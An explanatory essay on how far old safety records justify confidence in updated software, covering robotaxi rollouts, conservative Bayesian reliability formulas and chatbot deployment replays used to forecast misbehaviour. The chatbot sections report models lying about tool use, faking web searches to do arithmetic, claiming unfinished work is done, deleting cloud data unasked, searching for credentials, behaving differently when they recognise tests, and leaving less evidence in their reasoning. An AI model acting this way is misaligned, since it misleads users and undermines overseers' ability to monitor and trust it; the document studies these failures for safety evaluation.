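Suppose all 4,488 of Waymo's cars drove day and night and each monitor made ten decisions a second. The fleet would make 10 billion decisions in less than three days, but 10 trillion would take about seven years. Salako and Muhammad say that their results apply only between significant software updates, so all those decisions would have to come from one version. The exact figures don't transfer to Waymo, because they assume a simplified monitor and illustrative targets, and successive decisions in a real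 car aren't independent. Even so, a log should record what kind of failure occurred and which version was driving.

### What a staged rollout can notice

After a release passes its tests, the developer can watch it on real roads. How much this adds to the test evidence depends on how often the event being measured happens.

Suppose the old version would average nine events over a certain distance. It would have 15 or more by chance only about 4% of the time, so 15 is a reasonable alarm threshold. If the new version has twice the old rate, it would average 18 events over the same distance and reach the threshold about 79% of the time. A developer therefore needs enough driving for about nine events at the old rate to have a good chance of noticing a doubling.

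The table applies this to Waymo's pace of 3.9 million miles a week. The rate for needless hard braking is invented, and the other two are Waymo's own crash rates.

| Event | Old rate | Miles to notice a doubling | With 1% of the fleet | With 10% | With the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless hard braking | 1 per 1,000 miles | 9,000 | 1.6 days | 4 hours | 23 minutes |
| Injury crash | 0.67 per million miles | 13 million | 6.6 years | 8 months | 24 days |
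| Serious crash | 0.011 per million miles | 820 million | 400 years | 40 years | 4 years |

A staged rollout to a few dozen cars would reveal a hard-braking problem within two days, before most passengers had ridden with the new version. It would hardly help with serious crashes, because even the whole fleet would need to run one version for four years to reveal a problem.

Injury crashes fall in between. Waymo's recent rollouts have taken about two weeks. If the cars switch over at a steady pace, the new version drives about 3.9 million miles in that time. It would be expected to have 2.6 injury crashes at the old rate, or 5.2 if the rate doubled. An alarm set at six crashes would again rarely go off falsely, but it would catch a doubling only 42% of the time. So if the alarm doesn't go off during a rollout, that is weak evidence that the injury crash rate hasn't doubled.

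These figures also assume that Waymo knows the old rate exactly and that the first cars to get the update drive on typical streets. If those cars start in an easier city, a worse version could look better than the old one.

Rollouts are much better at revealing new kinds of failure, because one case can be enough. A failure that happens on average at least once every 1.3 million miles has at least a 95% chance of appearing in 3.9 million miles. But the conditions that trigger it have to occur during the rollout. The release that Waymo linked to its school-bus fault had reached most of the fleet before the first known incident, partly because it went out when schools were just reopening.

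Because crashes are scarce, developers can count near-collisions and hard braking instead. This is reasonable if those events rise and fall with serious crashes. An update could change that relationship, for example by making the car brake more gently in ordinary traffic but react later in an emergency. Hard braking would then become less frequent while the car became more dangerous.

### Expanding in step with experience

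A staged rollout is one example of letting a system operate a little, then more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how much more operation a clean record can justify.

In the simplest version of the method, the assessor states only one belief before the system starts operating, which is the probability that it has no fault that could cause a mishap (for example, 90%). After the system has operated for some time without a mishap, the assessor assumes the least favourable failure rate for the 10% chance that it does have such a fault, and calculates the chance that the next period will also be free of mishaps.

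In the least favourable case, a faulty system had about a 70% chance of completing the past driving without a mishap, but has only a 17% chance of completing another five times as much. The clean record lowers the probability that the system is faulty in this way from 10% to about 7%. The chance of a mishap over the next five times as much driving is then about 6%, so the assessor can be 94% confident that there won't be one. If the assessor starts out 92% confident that the system isn't faulty, instead of 90%, that figure rises to 95%.

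Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for the amount of future operation that meets the required confidence. If the horizon is five times the past operation, a fleet of constant size that has run for two months can run for another ten. A growing fleet uses up the horizon faster. If the horizon is k times the past operation and cars join at a steady rate, it lasts only √(k + 1) − 1 times the past period in calendar time. For k = 5 that is about 1.45, so a year of safe growth justifies almost another year and a half. If the starting belief is only 72%, k falls to 0.5, which justifies further operation of at most half the past amount.

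The method suits a fleet of mining trucks that do one job with software that seldom changes, but it is harder to apply to robotaxis. Few people would give a complex, machine-learned driver a 90% chance of having no dangerous fault, so the assessor can only believe that failures are very rare, which works only over a limited distance. A single mishap also destroys the confidence, and Bishop and colleagues don't yet have a way to continue after one.

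The method also assumes that the same system is driving throughout. Waymo's expansion in Dallas shows how unlikely that is. The company opened the service to people on its interest list in February 2026 and carried nearly 150,000 of them before opening it to everyone on 4 August, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). If a version lasts about 11 weeks, the software changed about twice in between, so some of the clean trips that might justify the August expansion came from versions no longer in use.

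One response is to restart the calculation with each release, which wouldn't necessarily be slow. If the horizon is five times the past record, total mileage can grow sixfold at each step. A release that starts with 1,000 miles can then reach more than 46 million in six steps, which is about the total mileage of a version over its lifetime.

The greater difficulty is that every release brings its own chance of a dangerous fault. If an assessor is 90% confident that one unchanged system is harmless, the chance that it ever has a mishap is at most 10%. But Waymo makes about five releases a year. If the assessor is separately 90% confident in each, the chance that all five are harmless is 0.9⁵, or 59%. To be 95% sure about the whole year, the assessor would need to start with 99% confidence in every release.

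Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their model holds only for short periods between upgrades. They say it can still help if the developer convincingly shows that a change hasn't reduced safety, because the assessor can then count the old version's experience as the new one's, and any error this introduces will be pessimistic. But for severe crashes, neither the scenario tests nor the rollout can directly establish that the new version fails no more often than the old one (the no-worse claim), so the assessor has to assign a probability to that claim.

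## Can conversations with an old chatbot forecast how a new one will behave?

Recorded conversations are easier to reuse in testing than recorded driving. Mobileye objected to replays because a recording of traffic can't show how other drivers would have reacted to a new planner. But a chatbot finishes its answer before the user responds, so a developer can take a real conversation, remove the old model's last answer and have the new model write its own. With enough conversations, the developer can count the new model's bad answers before any user sees them.

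OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested it on the company's GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used only the "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before answering.

### How the replay works

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep everything up to and including the chosen message and discard the rest.
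2. The new model writes the next answer, in an environment that resembles the real service.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers fix a grader for each known kind of misbehaviour, which in practice is a set of instructions to another language model. The share of answers that it flags is the forecast, and they freeze it.
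5. After the release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Unlike the scenario tests for cars, a random sample of conversations already contains each type of request in roughly the right proportion.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 use in March, and about 200,000 came from each of the other three models. The researchers left out business accounts, the coding agent Codex, other companies' software that connects to the models, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data for improvements. The forecasts therefore cover a large part of ordinary ChatGPT use, but far from everything the models do.

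Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. On 20 April, after the release, they replaced it with forecasts from an improved replay, and they looked at the outcomes the next day. They made the comparisons for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

### Getting the direction right

The simplest use of a forecast is to learn whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's usual test for this, uses real prompts that earlier models answered badly. In the 13 cases where the rate in service later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Those cases all concern prohibited content, such as hate or sexual material. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the study, which include lying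 about tools and fabricating facts, the replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

The gap between 92% and 54% depends heavily on extremist content, which accounts for three of the six misses by the Challenging Prompts test. No model gave a bad answer on that part of the test, so it couldn't show a rise or a fall. In the other ten cases, the replay was right nine times and the test seven times. The replay's success with extremist content is also weak evidence. For GPT-5.4, the simulated rate rose from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 answers, a difference of about one flagged answer in a sample of 200,000.

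Williams and colleagues also compared the size of the forecast rates with the real ones. Across 60 forecasts (20 kinds of misbehaviour in three releases), the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would mean the points lie on a straight line. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

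Both figures are less impressive than they seem, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. The graders flagged GPT-5.4 for fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 answers, and for extremist content in about 5. Any forecast that puts the common kinds high and the rare kinds low will have a high correlation, and the old model's rates already do that. Using the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for simply assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

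### The old rates were hard to beat

Assuming that nothing will change is the simplest possible use of an old record. Williams and colleagues call it the previous-rate baseline, and they had registered the hypothesis that the replay would beat it. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in service | Forecast from replay | GPT-5.4 in service |
|---|---|---|---|
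| Claiming unfinished work is done | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

To compare the two methods, the researchers scored each forecast rate q by how improbable it made the real outcome, K bad answers out of N:

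score = −[K ln q + (N − K) ln(1 − q)] / N

A lower score is better. The replay had the lower score for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly higher. If neither method were better, the replay would do at least this well about 66% of the time (p = 0.66), so the result doesn't support the hypothesis.

The forecasts registered before the release had done no better (also 11 of 20, p = 0.64). The April set looked better at first, at 12 of 20 (p = 0.20), but the researchers then found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. This error had made the old record look like a worse guide than it was.

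Common failures dominate this average. Excluding fabricated facts would have put the replay ahead of the old rates, while excluding lying about tools would have put it much further behind. OpenAI hasn't shown that the replay is better than the old rates overall, but one release with 20 categories is too little data to rule that out.

The replay was more useful in categories where the rate changed more. In 11 categories, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the replay's forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in 8 of them. In the 9 steadier categories, it was closer in only 3. A developer relying on the old record would have expected 65 lies about tools per 100,000 answers. The replay predicted 198, and the actual figure was 207.

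Before a release, though, nobody knows which rates will change, and the developer can see only where the replay predicts a change. On the published rates, the replay differed from GPT-5.2's record by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and it was closer to the actual rate in only four of them. A large predicted change is a good reason to investigate, but on this evidence it doesn't justify discarding the old rate.

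It might be better to take the level from the old record and only the change from the replay. The replay underestimated harassment for both models, giving 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, when the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. The ratio between its two figures (0.97) is therefore more useful than either figure. Multiplying 56.0 by 0.97 gives 54, which is much closer to 63.4 than 36.5 is. Across the 27 comparisons that the paper lists for prohibited content, the median error is about 1.55 for the replay alone, 1.47 for the old rate alone and 1.42 for the combination. Differences that small could easily be chance.

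### Rates that move while the model stays

The old model's rates of misbehaviour weren't constant either. Williams and colleagues looked at weekly rates and found that the median variation was greater within one deployment than between neighbouring deployments. The order reversed only above the 75th percentile, so the largest changes came with new models.

OpenAI changed system prompts and made other adjustments during those deployments, so some of the variation within a deployment may come from small updates. Some of it is also bound to be chance. GPT-5.2's sample averages about 27,000 conversations a week, so a failure that occurs 5 times in 100,000 answers would turn up only once or twice a week. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that replacing a model usually matters less than the passing of a few weeks.

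Still, the pattern fits what Salako and colleagues assumed about software in general, that a change can radically reduce reliability but rarely does. The old rates were a good forecast for most kinds of misbehaviour but a bad one for a few, so anyone who relies on them alone risks a bad forecast for the failure they care about.

### The calculator problem

GPT-5.1 introduced a new kind of misbehaviour, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues report that their audit of replayed conversations would have found this before the release, even though the original conversations came from a model that wasn't known to do it. This is probably the best argument for the method, since nobody could have predicted calculator hacking by counting GPT-5's failures. However, they ran the audit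 after the release, and calculator hacking was common enough to be fairly easy to find.

The replay's worst forecast was also for calculator hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much better guess. Chance in sampling can't explain an error that large, because 200,000 answers would contain about 70 cases at the real rate and the forecast corresponds to about 3.

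To find out what went wrong, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. If the replayed answers show a different rate from the real ones, the replay environment must differ from the real service, because changed user behaviour can't explain the difference. They then compared this replay with the original one, which used GPT-5.2's conversations. Both replays use the same model and environment, so any difference comes from the conversations.

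Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replayed answers and the software that runs the real service, and they say they have since fixed it. If they are right, future forecasts should have far fewer large errors, but the study doesn't test the fix on a new release.

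### Questions age more slowly than answers

An old conversation records what a person asked and what the old model answered. The new model may behave differently, so the old answers are no longer direct evidence of what it will do. But the questions depend mostly on the users, who just after an update are largely the same people with the same problems, so the old prompts can remain useful.

The separation isn't perfect, because the earlier part of a long conversation also contains the old model's answers. If GPT-5.4 had answered from the start, the conversation might never have reached the point where it takes over from GPT-5.2. But the factor of 2.5 includes this effect too, since GPT-5.4's own conversations contain its own earlier answers. For this one release, changes in users and the old model's answers together made only a moderate difference, even in the worst category.

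A single replayed answer still can't show how the user would have replied or what the model would have done next. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. That is reassuring for failures that a grader can see in one answer, but it provides little evidence about harms that build up over weeks of conversation, such as dependence on the chatbot.

Old prompts lose some of their value for forecasting a new model's behaviour. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given kind of misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

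Outsiders can't see OpenAI's private conversations, but they can download WildChat. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used it to extend the test to five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. An outsider could therefore tell a failure that happens once in 1,000 answers from one that happens once in 100,000, but could seldom tell whether an update had doubled a rate. In the WildChat replays, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the same rate as in real use.

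The method worked much worse for six kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools, that the researchers associate with agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). Its errors were about 37 times as large for these as for the other kinds. WildChat conversations are of little use for predicting behaviour on such tasks, since about two thirds of those sampled contain at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting.

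Outside researchers also can't usually read a model's chain of thought, which the graders use to judge whether the model was being deceptive. In the main study, hiding the chain of thought raised the average error for these categories from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error for concealed uncertainty, however, grew about threefold.

### Why not write new test questions?

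Developers could avoid using people's conversations by writing their own test questions, but models can often distinguish these from real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six models responded to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, although most people would expect a model that recognises a test to do better. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what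 the test was for improved its score substantially, and giving it a wrong purpose lowered the score.

A conventional test can therefore make a new model look more or less safe than it is, and it is hard to guess which. Using real conversations avoids most of this problem, although some clues that the model is being tested remain. In the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one reply says that failing tools and other surprises make models mention tests in both real and simulated use.

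### When the chatbot can act

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model uses tools. An agent that edits code may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would solve this, but the model could then delete the data or leak the secrets that the test is supposed to protect.

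Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' replies. They gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool replies and read-only access to some services. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex. A judge model then compared a real and a simulated version of the same task and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% with it, when random guessing would give 50%.

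OpenAI has since used the method on a more capable model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of Sol's, a 53% reduction. With counts this small, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Searching for passwords and other credentials became more common even though the total fell.

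Sol was also a fairly easy comparison. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it reported that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted in coding tasks.

The Astra replay imitated real work less convincingly. The judge picked the simulated version 42.6% of the time, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI notes that the original traffic came from a mix of models, which makes the last comparison uncertain. Excluding tasks where either model mentioned a test gives a similar reduction in severe flags, about 57%, but this can't remove cases where a model suspected a test without writing it down.

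### Rare failures and new uses

Like a safety record, a replay can only count failures that occur often enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI says the method, as used in the study, can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million.

ChatGPT's past conversations provide plenty of prompts, so the limit is the cost of generating and grading the answers. A developer can learn more for the same money by replaying more of the conversations that look risky and then correcting for the skewed sample. If all the failures occurred in an identifiable 1% of conversations, replaying a million of those would be as informative as replaying 100 million at random. This doesn't help find failures in conversations that don't look risky.

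An audit can rule out unknown kinds of misbehaviour only above an even higher rate. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers audited about 700,000 of its real conversations and found no new kind. If, as they assumed, the audit would detect any kind with at least ten cases, this result rules out new kinds that occur more than about once in 35,000 answers. If the audit could reliably detect a single case, the usual formula for a clean record would give a limit of about one in 233,000.

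Old conversations are an even weaker guide when a model can do something new, because users will then ask for things they never asked of its predecessor. The GPT-5 releases in the study were similar products a few months apart, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the forecasts would hold after a sudden jump in capability. In an account of the safety of long-running models, OpenAI says that it paused internal use of a new model after incidents, and that tests should match the length and mix of real tasks. Replaying short chats would hardly match the tasks of an agent that works for days.

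### Who checks the graders and the forecasts?

The study used the same graders before and after each release. This makes the comparison fair, but it also allows a forecast to match the later measurement when both are wrong. If a grader misses nine out of ten lies about tools both in the replay and in real use, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is ten times the measured one.

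Graders also look only for what they are told to look for. General flattery, the fault in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, isn't one of the 20 categories, so the audit would have had to catch it. Several graders depend on the model's chain of thought, which may become less informative. OpenAI says that when Astra misbehaves, its chain of thought contains less incriminating evidence than those of earlier models.

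The published tests of these forecasts come from OpenAI's researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes the results and the limits the researchers acknowledge, but doesn't test either. Sheahan and Carroll compared 15 models from four companies on WildChat prompts, and their ranking agreed with one from Anthropic's separate testing tool in 53 of 55 pairs. This suggests the method can rank different companies' models, but both rankings may mostly reflect the models' general quality. The agreement also can't show that the forecast rates are right for the other companies' models, because OpenAI doesn't have those companies' conversations.

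In November 2026, the nonprofit evaluator Transluce announced a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, with its staff working at the company (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). The review could reveal weaknesses in the graders, but it doesn't replicate the forecasts.

OpenAI now uses these replays routinely. Its documentation of GPT-5.6 includes forecasts for ChatGPT and for internal use, and *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation among the company's current methods. If OpenAI publishes both the forecast and the rate observed after release for every model, outsiders can see how often the forecasts are wrong. They would still have to trust OpenAI's figure for the observed rate, since only OpenAI can count what happened in its users' private conversations.

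## How much can the old record count, in numbers?

Driving tests and replayed conversations cannot show directly that a new version is no more prone to the rarest failures than the old one, so an assessor has to assign a probability to that claim. Since 2020, researchers at City, University of London, and their colleagues have been working out how much an old safety record counts once the assessor has chosen that probability. The answer depends more on exactly what the assessor believes about the update than on the length of the record.

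### One version at a time

The old version, A, has an unknown probability X_A of failing in any one trial, and the new version, B, has an unknown probability X_B. A trial might be a mile, a trip or a conversation, and a clean trial is one without a failure. The assessor wants to know whether X_B is within a required limit, p.

Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a prior, in which the assessor states how probable every possible value of X_B is, and then updates it with evidence. However, nobody can defend a complete prior. An engineer might be able to argue that a car is 90% likely to meet a certain target, but not that a rate of three failures per billion miles is exactly twice as likely as a rate of four.

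Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs. It then finds, among all the priors that fit those beliefs, the one that gives the lowest final confidence. Salako and colleagues use the assessor's confidence, t, that the developers reached their "engineering goal", e, which is stricter than p.

Suppose a single version then completes n clean trials. In the worst prior, a version that met the goal has a failure probability of exactly e, and a version that missed it has one just above p. A much worse version would probably have failed by now, so the one most likely to slip through is the one that only just breaks the limit. The lowest possible confidence that the version is within the limit is:

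confidence = t(1 − e)^n / [t(1 − e)^n + (1 − t)(1 − p)^n]

The numerator is the chance that the version met its goal and passed the trials. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the version missed its goal but still passed.

For road deaths, Bishop and colleagues find that an assessor who starts out 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than the average American driver needs only 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as that driver. At Waymo's pace, that takes about 18 weeks instead of 16 months, which is still longer than the 11 weeks or so that a version may last. Those miles also add only five percentage points to the 90% confidence the assessor had before the car had driven at all.

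*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes the method's conservatism as relative, not absolute. The method finds the worst case only among the priors that fit the stated beliefs, so if the 90% was too high, the final figure can be too high as well.

### Why A's estimate is a bad starting point for B

After the old system, A, has been in service for years, an assessor may have a good estimate of its failure probability, with the remaining uncertainty written as a distribution. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves that using this distribution as the prior for the new system, B, and then updating it with B's own trials is too optimistic, even if B is certainly no worse than A.

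The shortcut causes harm only once B starts to pass trials. A's distribution gives some probability to very bad failure rates, and B's clean trials soon make those implausible, which shifts belief to much lower rates. But knowing that B is no worse than A leaves open how much better it is. The update may have turned a bad A into a mediocre B, or left a good A no better. A mediocre version passes far more trials than a bad one, so B's clean trials are weaker evidence than they appear under the shortcut.

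The table below uses an example from Littlewood and colleagues in which the best estimate for A is about one failure in 1,000 trials. The middle column shows the result of updating A's distribution directly. The last column gives their worst case for an assessor who is certain that B is at least as good as A.

| Clean trials of B | Expected failures per million, using A's distribution | Expected failures per million, worst case |
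|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 999 |
| 1,000 | 473 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 138 |
| 100,000 | 9 | 26 |

After 100,000 clean trials, the shortcut gives a failure probability about a third as high as the one the assessor can safely claim.

However, nobody is ever certain that an update is safe, and even a small doubt can greatly raise the expected failure probability. Suppose the assessor knows that the old version, A, fails exactly once in 1,000 trials, and is 90% confident that the new version, B, is no worse. If B is worse, it might fail every time, so its expected failure probability could be as high as about 10%.

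A short test removes most of this. In a similar example, ten clean trials bring the worst case down from 11% to 0.5%. But no amount of further testing brings it below one in 1,000, because the assessor had said only that A was probably at least that good, and B might be no better than A. To get a lower figure, an assessor has to say how likely it is that A is much better than one in 1,000.

### Versions as draws from one process

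Safety analysts in the nuclear industry have used another method, the two-stage model. It assumes that a developer's process first sets a typical failure rate and a spread around it, and that each system then gets its own rate, as if drawn at random from that range. An assessor uses the records of earlier systems to estimate the typical rate and the spread, and from these estimates what failure rate to expect from the next system. Koopman's suggestion that a company with a billion miles could point to how well it controls changes is an informal version of this method.

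Littlewood and colleagues object that this approach requires a prior for the process itself, covering every possible typical level and spread, which is even harder to defend than a prior for one system. They also object that the earlier systems must be closely comparable with the new one and have worked in the same conditions, which is hard to show for software.

For Waymo, the difficult part would be estimating the spread in crash rates between versions. About three serious crashes in 271 million miles are too few to show whether some versions were worse than others. The same miles include around 180 injury crashes, so the company could probably estimate the spread for those if it divided the crashes and miles by version.

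The basic model also ignores which version B was developed from. It treats B as a fresh draw, so a mile driven by A counts no more than a mile driven by a version from five years ago, even though B may be A with a few changes. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* (2018) describes a related but more cautious method. It covers a new system from a process that has already produced several similar ones, all with long failure-free records, which robotaxi versions don't have.

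### When more success lowers confidence

The City researchers prefer to link B directly to A through the claim that B is no worse than A. In the simplest form of this claim, the assessor assigns probability f to X_B being no greater than X_A. At first, a longer clean record on A raises confidence in B.

Salako and colleagues apply this to deaths per mile. They set p at one death per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate, and e a hundred times lower. The assessor is 90% confident that each version meets e, and 95% confident that B is no worse than A. Putting these numbers into their formula, with no driving yet on B, gives:

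| Clean miles on A | Lowest confidence that B is within the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 90.0% |
| 1 | 89.5% |
| 100 million | 92.5% |
| 460 million | 94.1% |
| 1 billion | 93.9% |
| 10 billion | 86% |
| 50 billion | 10% |

Confidence falls because the assessor allows a 5% chance that B is worse than A but doesn't specify how that chance depends on A's safety. In the worst prior, B is worse only if A is superb, and B then just misses the limit. The first few hundred million clean miles raise confidence because they rule out a bad A, along with the case where B is no better. After that, more clean miles mainly help distinguish a superb A from a very good one. Under this prior, evidence that A is superb also makes it more likely that B is inadequate.

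The small drop after a single mile has a similar cause. The worst prior also includes a 5% chance that A fails on every mile while B meets its goal. A's first clean mile rules this case out, which lowers the probability that B meets its goal.

Salako and colleagues don't think real cars behave like this, and they expect readers to object to the belief that a superb A means an inadequate B. They think such a result may mean the assessor left out evidence or expressed it badly in mathematics. They also warn that an absurd prior can be the limiting case of plausible ones, so an unwelcome result is not enough reason to reject it.

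The better A proves to be, the harder it is for B to match, especially if B was a separate project. A's good record is therefore a reason to doubt that B is as good as A, but it gives little reason to think that B fails to meet a limit a hundred times looser than B's goal.

No robotaxi fleet counting deaths will run into this problem soon, because driving even 460 million miles on one version would take more than two years at Waymo's pace. A chatbot developer might run into it soon. If the limit is one failure in 10,000 answers and the goal is one in a million, the confidence in B given by the same formula peaks after 46,000 failure-free answers from A and is almost zero after 10 million. ChatGPT's users send 10 million messages in about six minutes, although checking the answers would take far longer.

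The simple claim can also be too weak to help. If the assessor is 90% confident that B met its goal but only 80% confident that B is no worse than A, f drops out of the formula, and A's clean miles never raise confidence in B.

### A claim that holds however good A is

*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) solves the problem with a stronger claim, called unconditional improvement. The assessor says that B has probability f of being no worse than A, whatever A's true failure probability is. Learning that A is very reliable then leaves f unchanged, so the worst-case prior can't put all the bad updates in the cases where A is very reliable.

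An assessor can honestly say this for some updates but not others. Repairs to known defects and added safety monitors can support it, because the reason to expect an improvement doesn't depend on how good A was. A separately built replacement usually can't, because A may have been unusually good for its kind.

With an unlimited clean history on A and n clean trials of B, the lowest possible confidence in B is:

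confidence = f(1 − e)^n / [f(1 − e)^n + (1 − f)(1 − p)^n]

This is the formula for a single version with f in place of t. A's driving, however much there is, only lets the assessor start from confidence in the update instead of confidence that B met its engineering goal.

At n = 0 the formula gives f. An assessor who is 90% confident in the update can't get a guarantee above 90% from the old miles alone, however many there are. The formula assumes that A's record is unlimited, so a real record guarantees less than the formula gives. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that if a regulator required no more confidence than f, B would in theory need no operational testing.

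The figures in this example are calculated from the formula and don't appear in the 2022 paper. The goal e is one failure in 10,000 trials and the limit p is one in 1,000, with f = 0.9 and t = 0.8. Before B's first trial, confidence is 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. Each clean trial multiplies the odds by (1 − e)/(1 − p), which is about 1.0009. After 1,000 clean trials, the odds are about 22 to 1, so confidence is 95.7%. Confidence reaches 99% after about 2,660 clean trials.

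Without A's record, the assessor starts from t, which means odds of 4 to 1, and needs about 3,560 clean trials to reach 99%. A's entire unlimited history is therefore worth about 900 clean trials of B. Its worth rises quickly with f:

| Confidence in the update (f) | Clean trials of B for 95% | Clean trials of B for 99% | What A's record is worth, in trials of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1,730 | 3,560 | 0 |
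| 0.90 | 830 | 2,660 | 900 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 1,830 | 1,730 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 3,560 |

A's record is useless in the first row because the assessor was already 80% confident in B without it. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues expect f to be higher than t in many real cases, because an added safety channel rarely makes a system less safe and machine-learned systems often miss their targets.

The formula gives a similar answer for deaths. Suppose the limit is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the goal is a rate a hundred times lower. If f is 90%, confidence in a new Waymo version starts at 90% and rises to about 93.5% after 43 million miles without a death, driven over 11 weeks. Reaching 95% would take 69 million such miles in total. The assessor could start at 95% by finding good reasons to raise f to that level. On these assumptions, better evidence about the update can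 raise confidence more than all the miles driven without a death before the next update.

Even this is generous to Waymo, whose record is neither unlimited nor free of fatal crashes.

All these figures also assume that trials are independent, but failures may come in clusters, as when several cars meet the same flooded road on one night. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, find that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". Their model adds one number, the chance that a failure is immediately followed by another. If that chance is one half, clean trials count for about half as much, and the example requires about 5,300 of them instead of 2,660. If it is close to one, a bad version will usually either fail throughout a test or pass all of it, so 1,000 clean trials are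 little better evidence than a single trial.

### A change of season

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, University of Warwick, August 2026) has the most recent result, which is about weather. The example is a car that stays in one city with the same software. Situation A is driving in autumn and winter, and situation B is driving in spring and summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of the driving in A and 9% in B, and the researchers choose f = 0.9 on that basis. The other numbers are the same as in the example above.

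They calculate that adding 1,000 old, clean winter scenarios to 200 clean summer ones raises confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%. They estimate that the 1,000 old scenarios replace about 120 new ones, so an old scenario is worth roughly an eighth of a new one.

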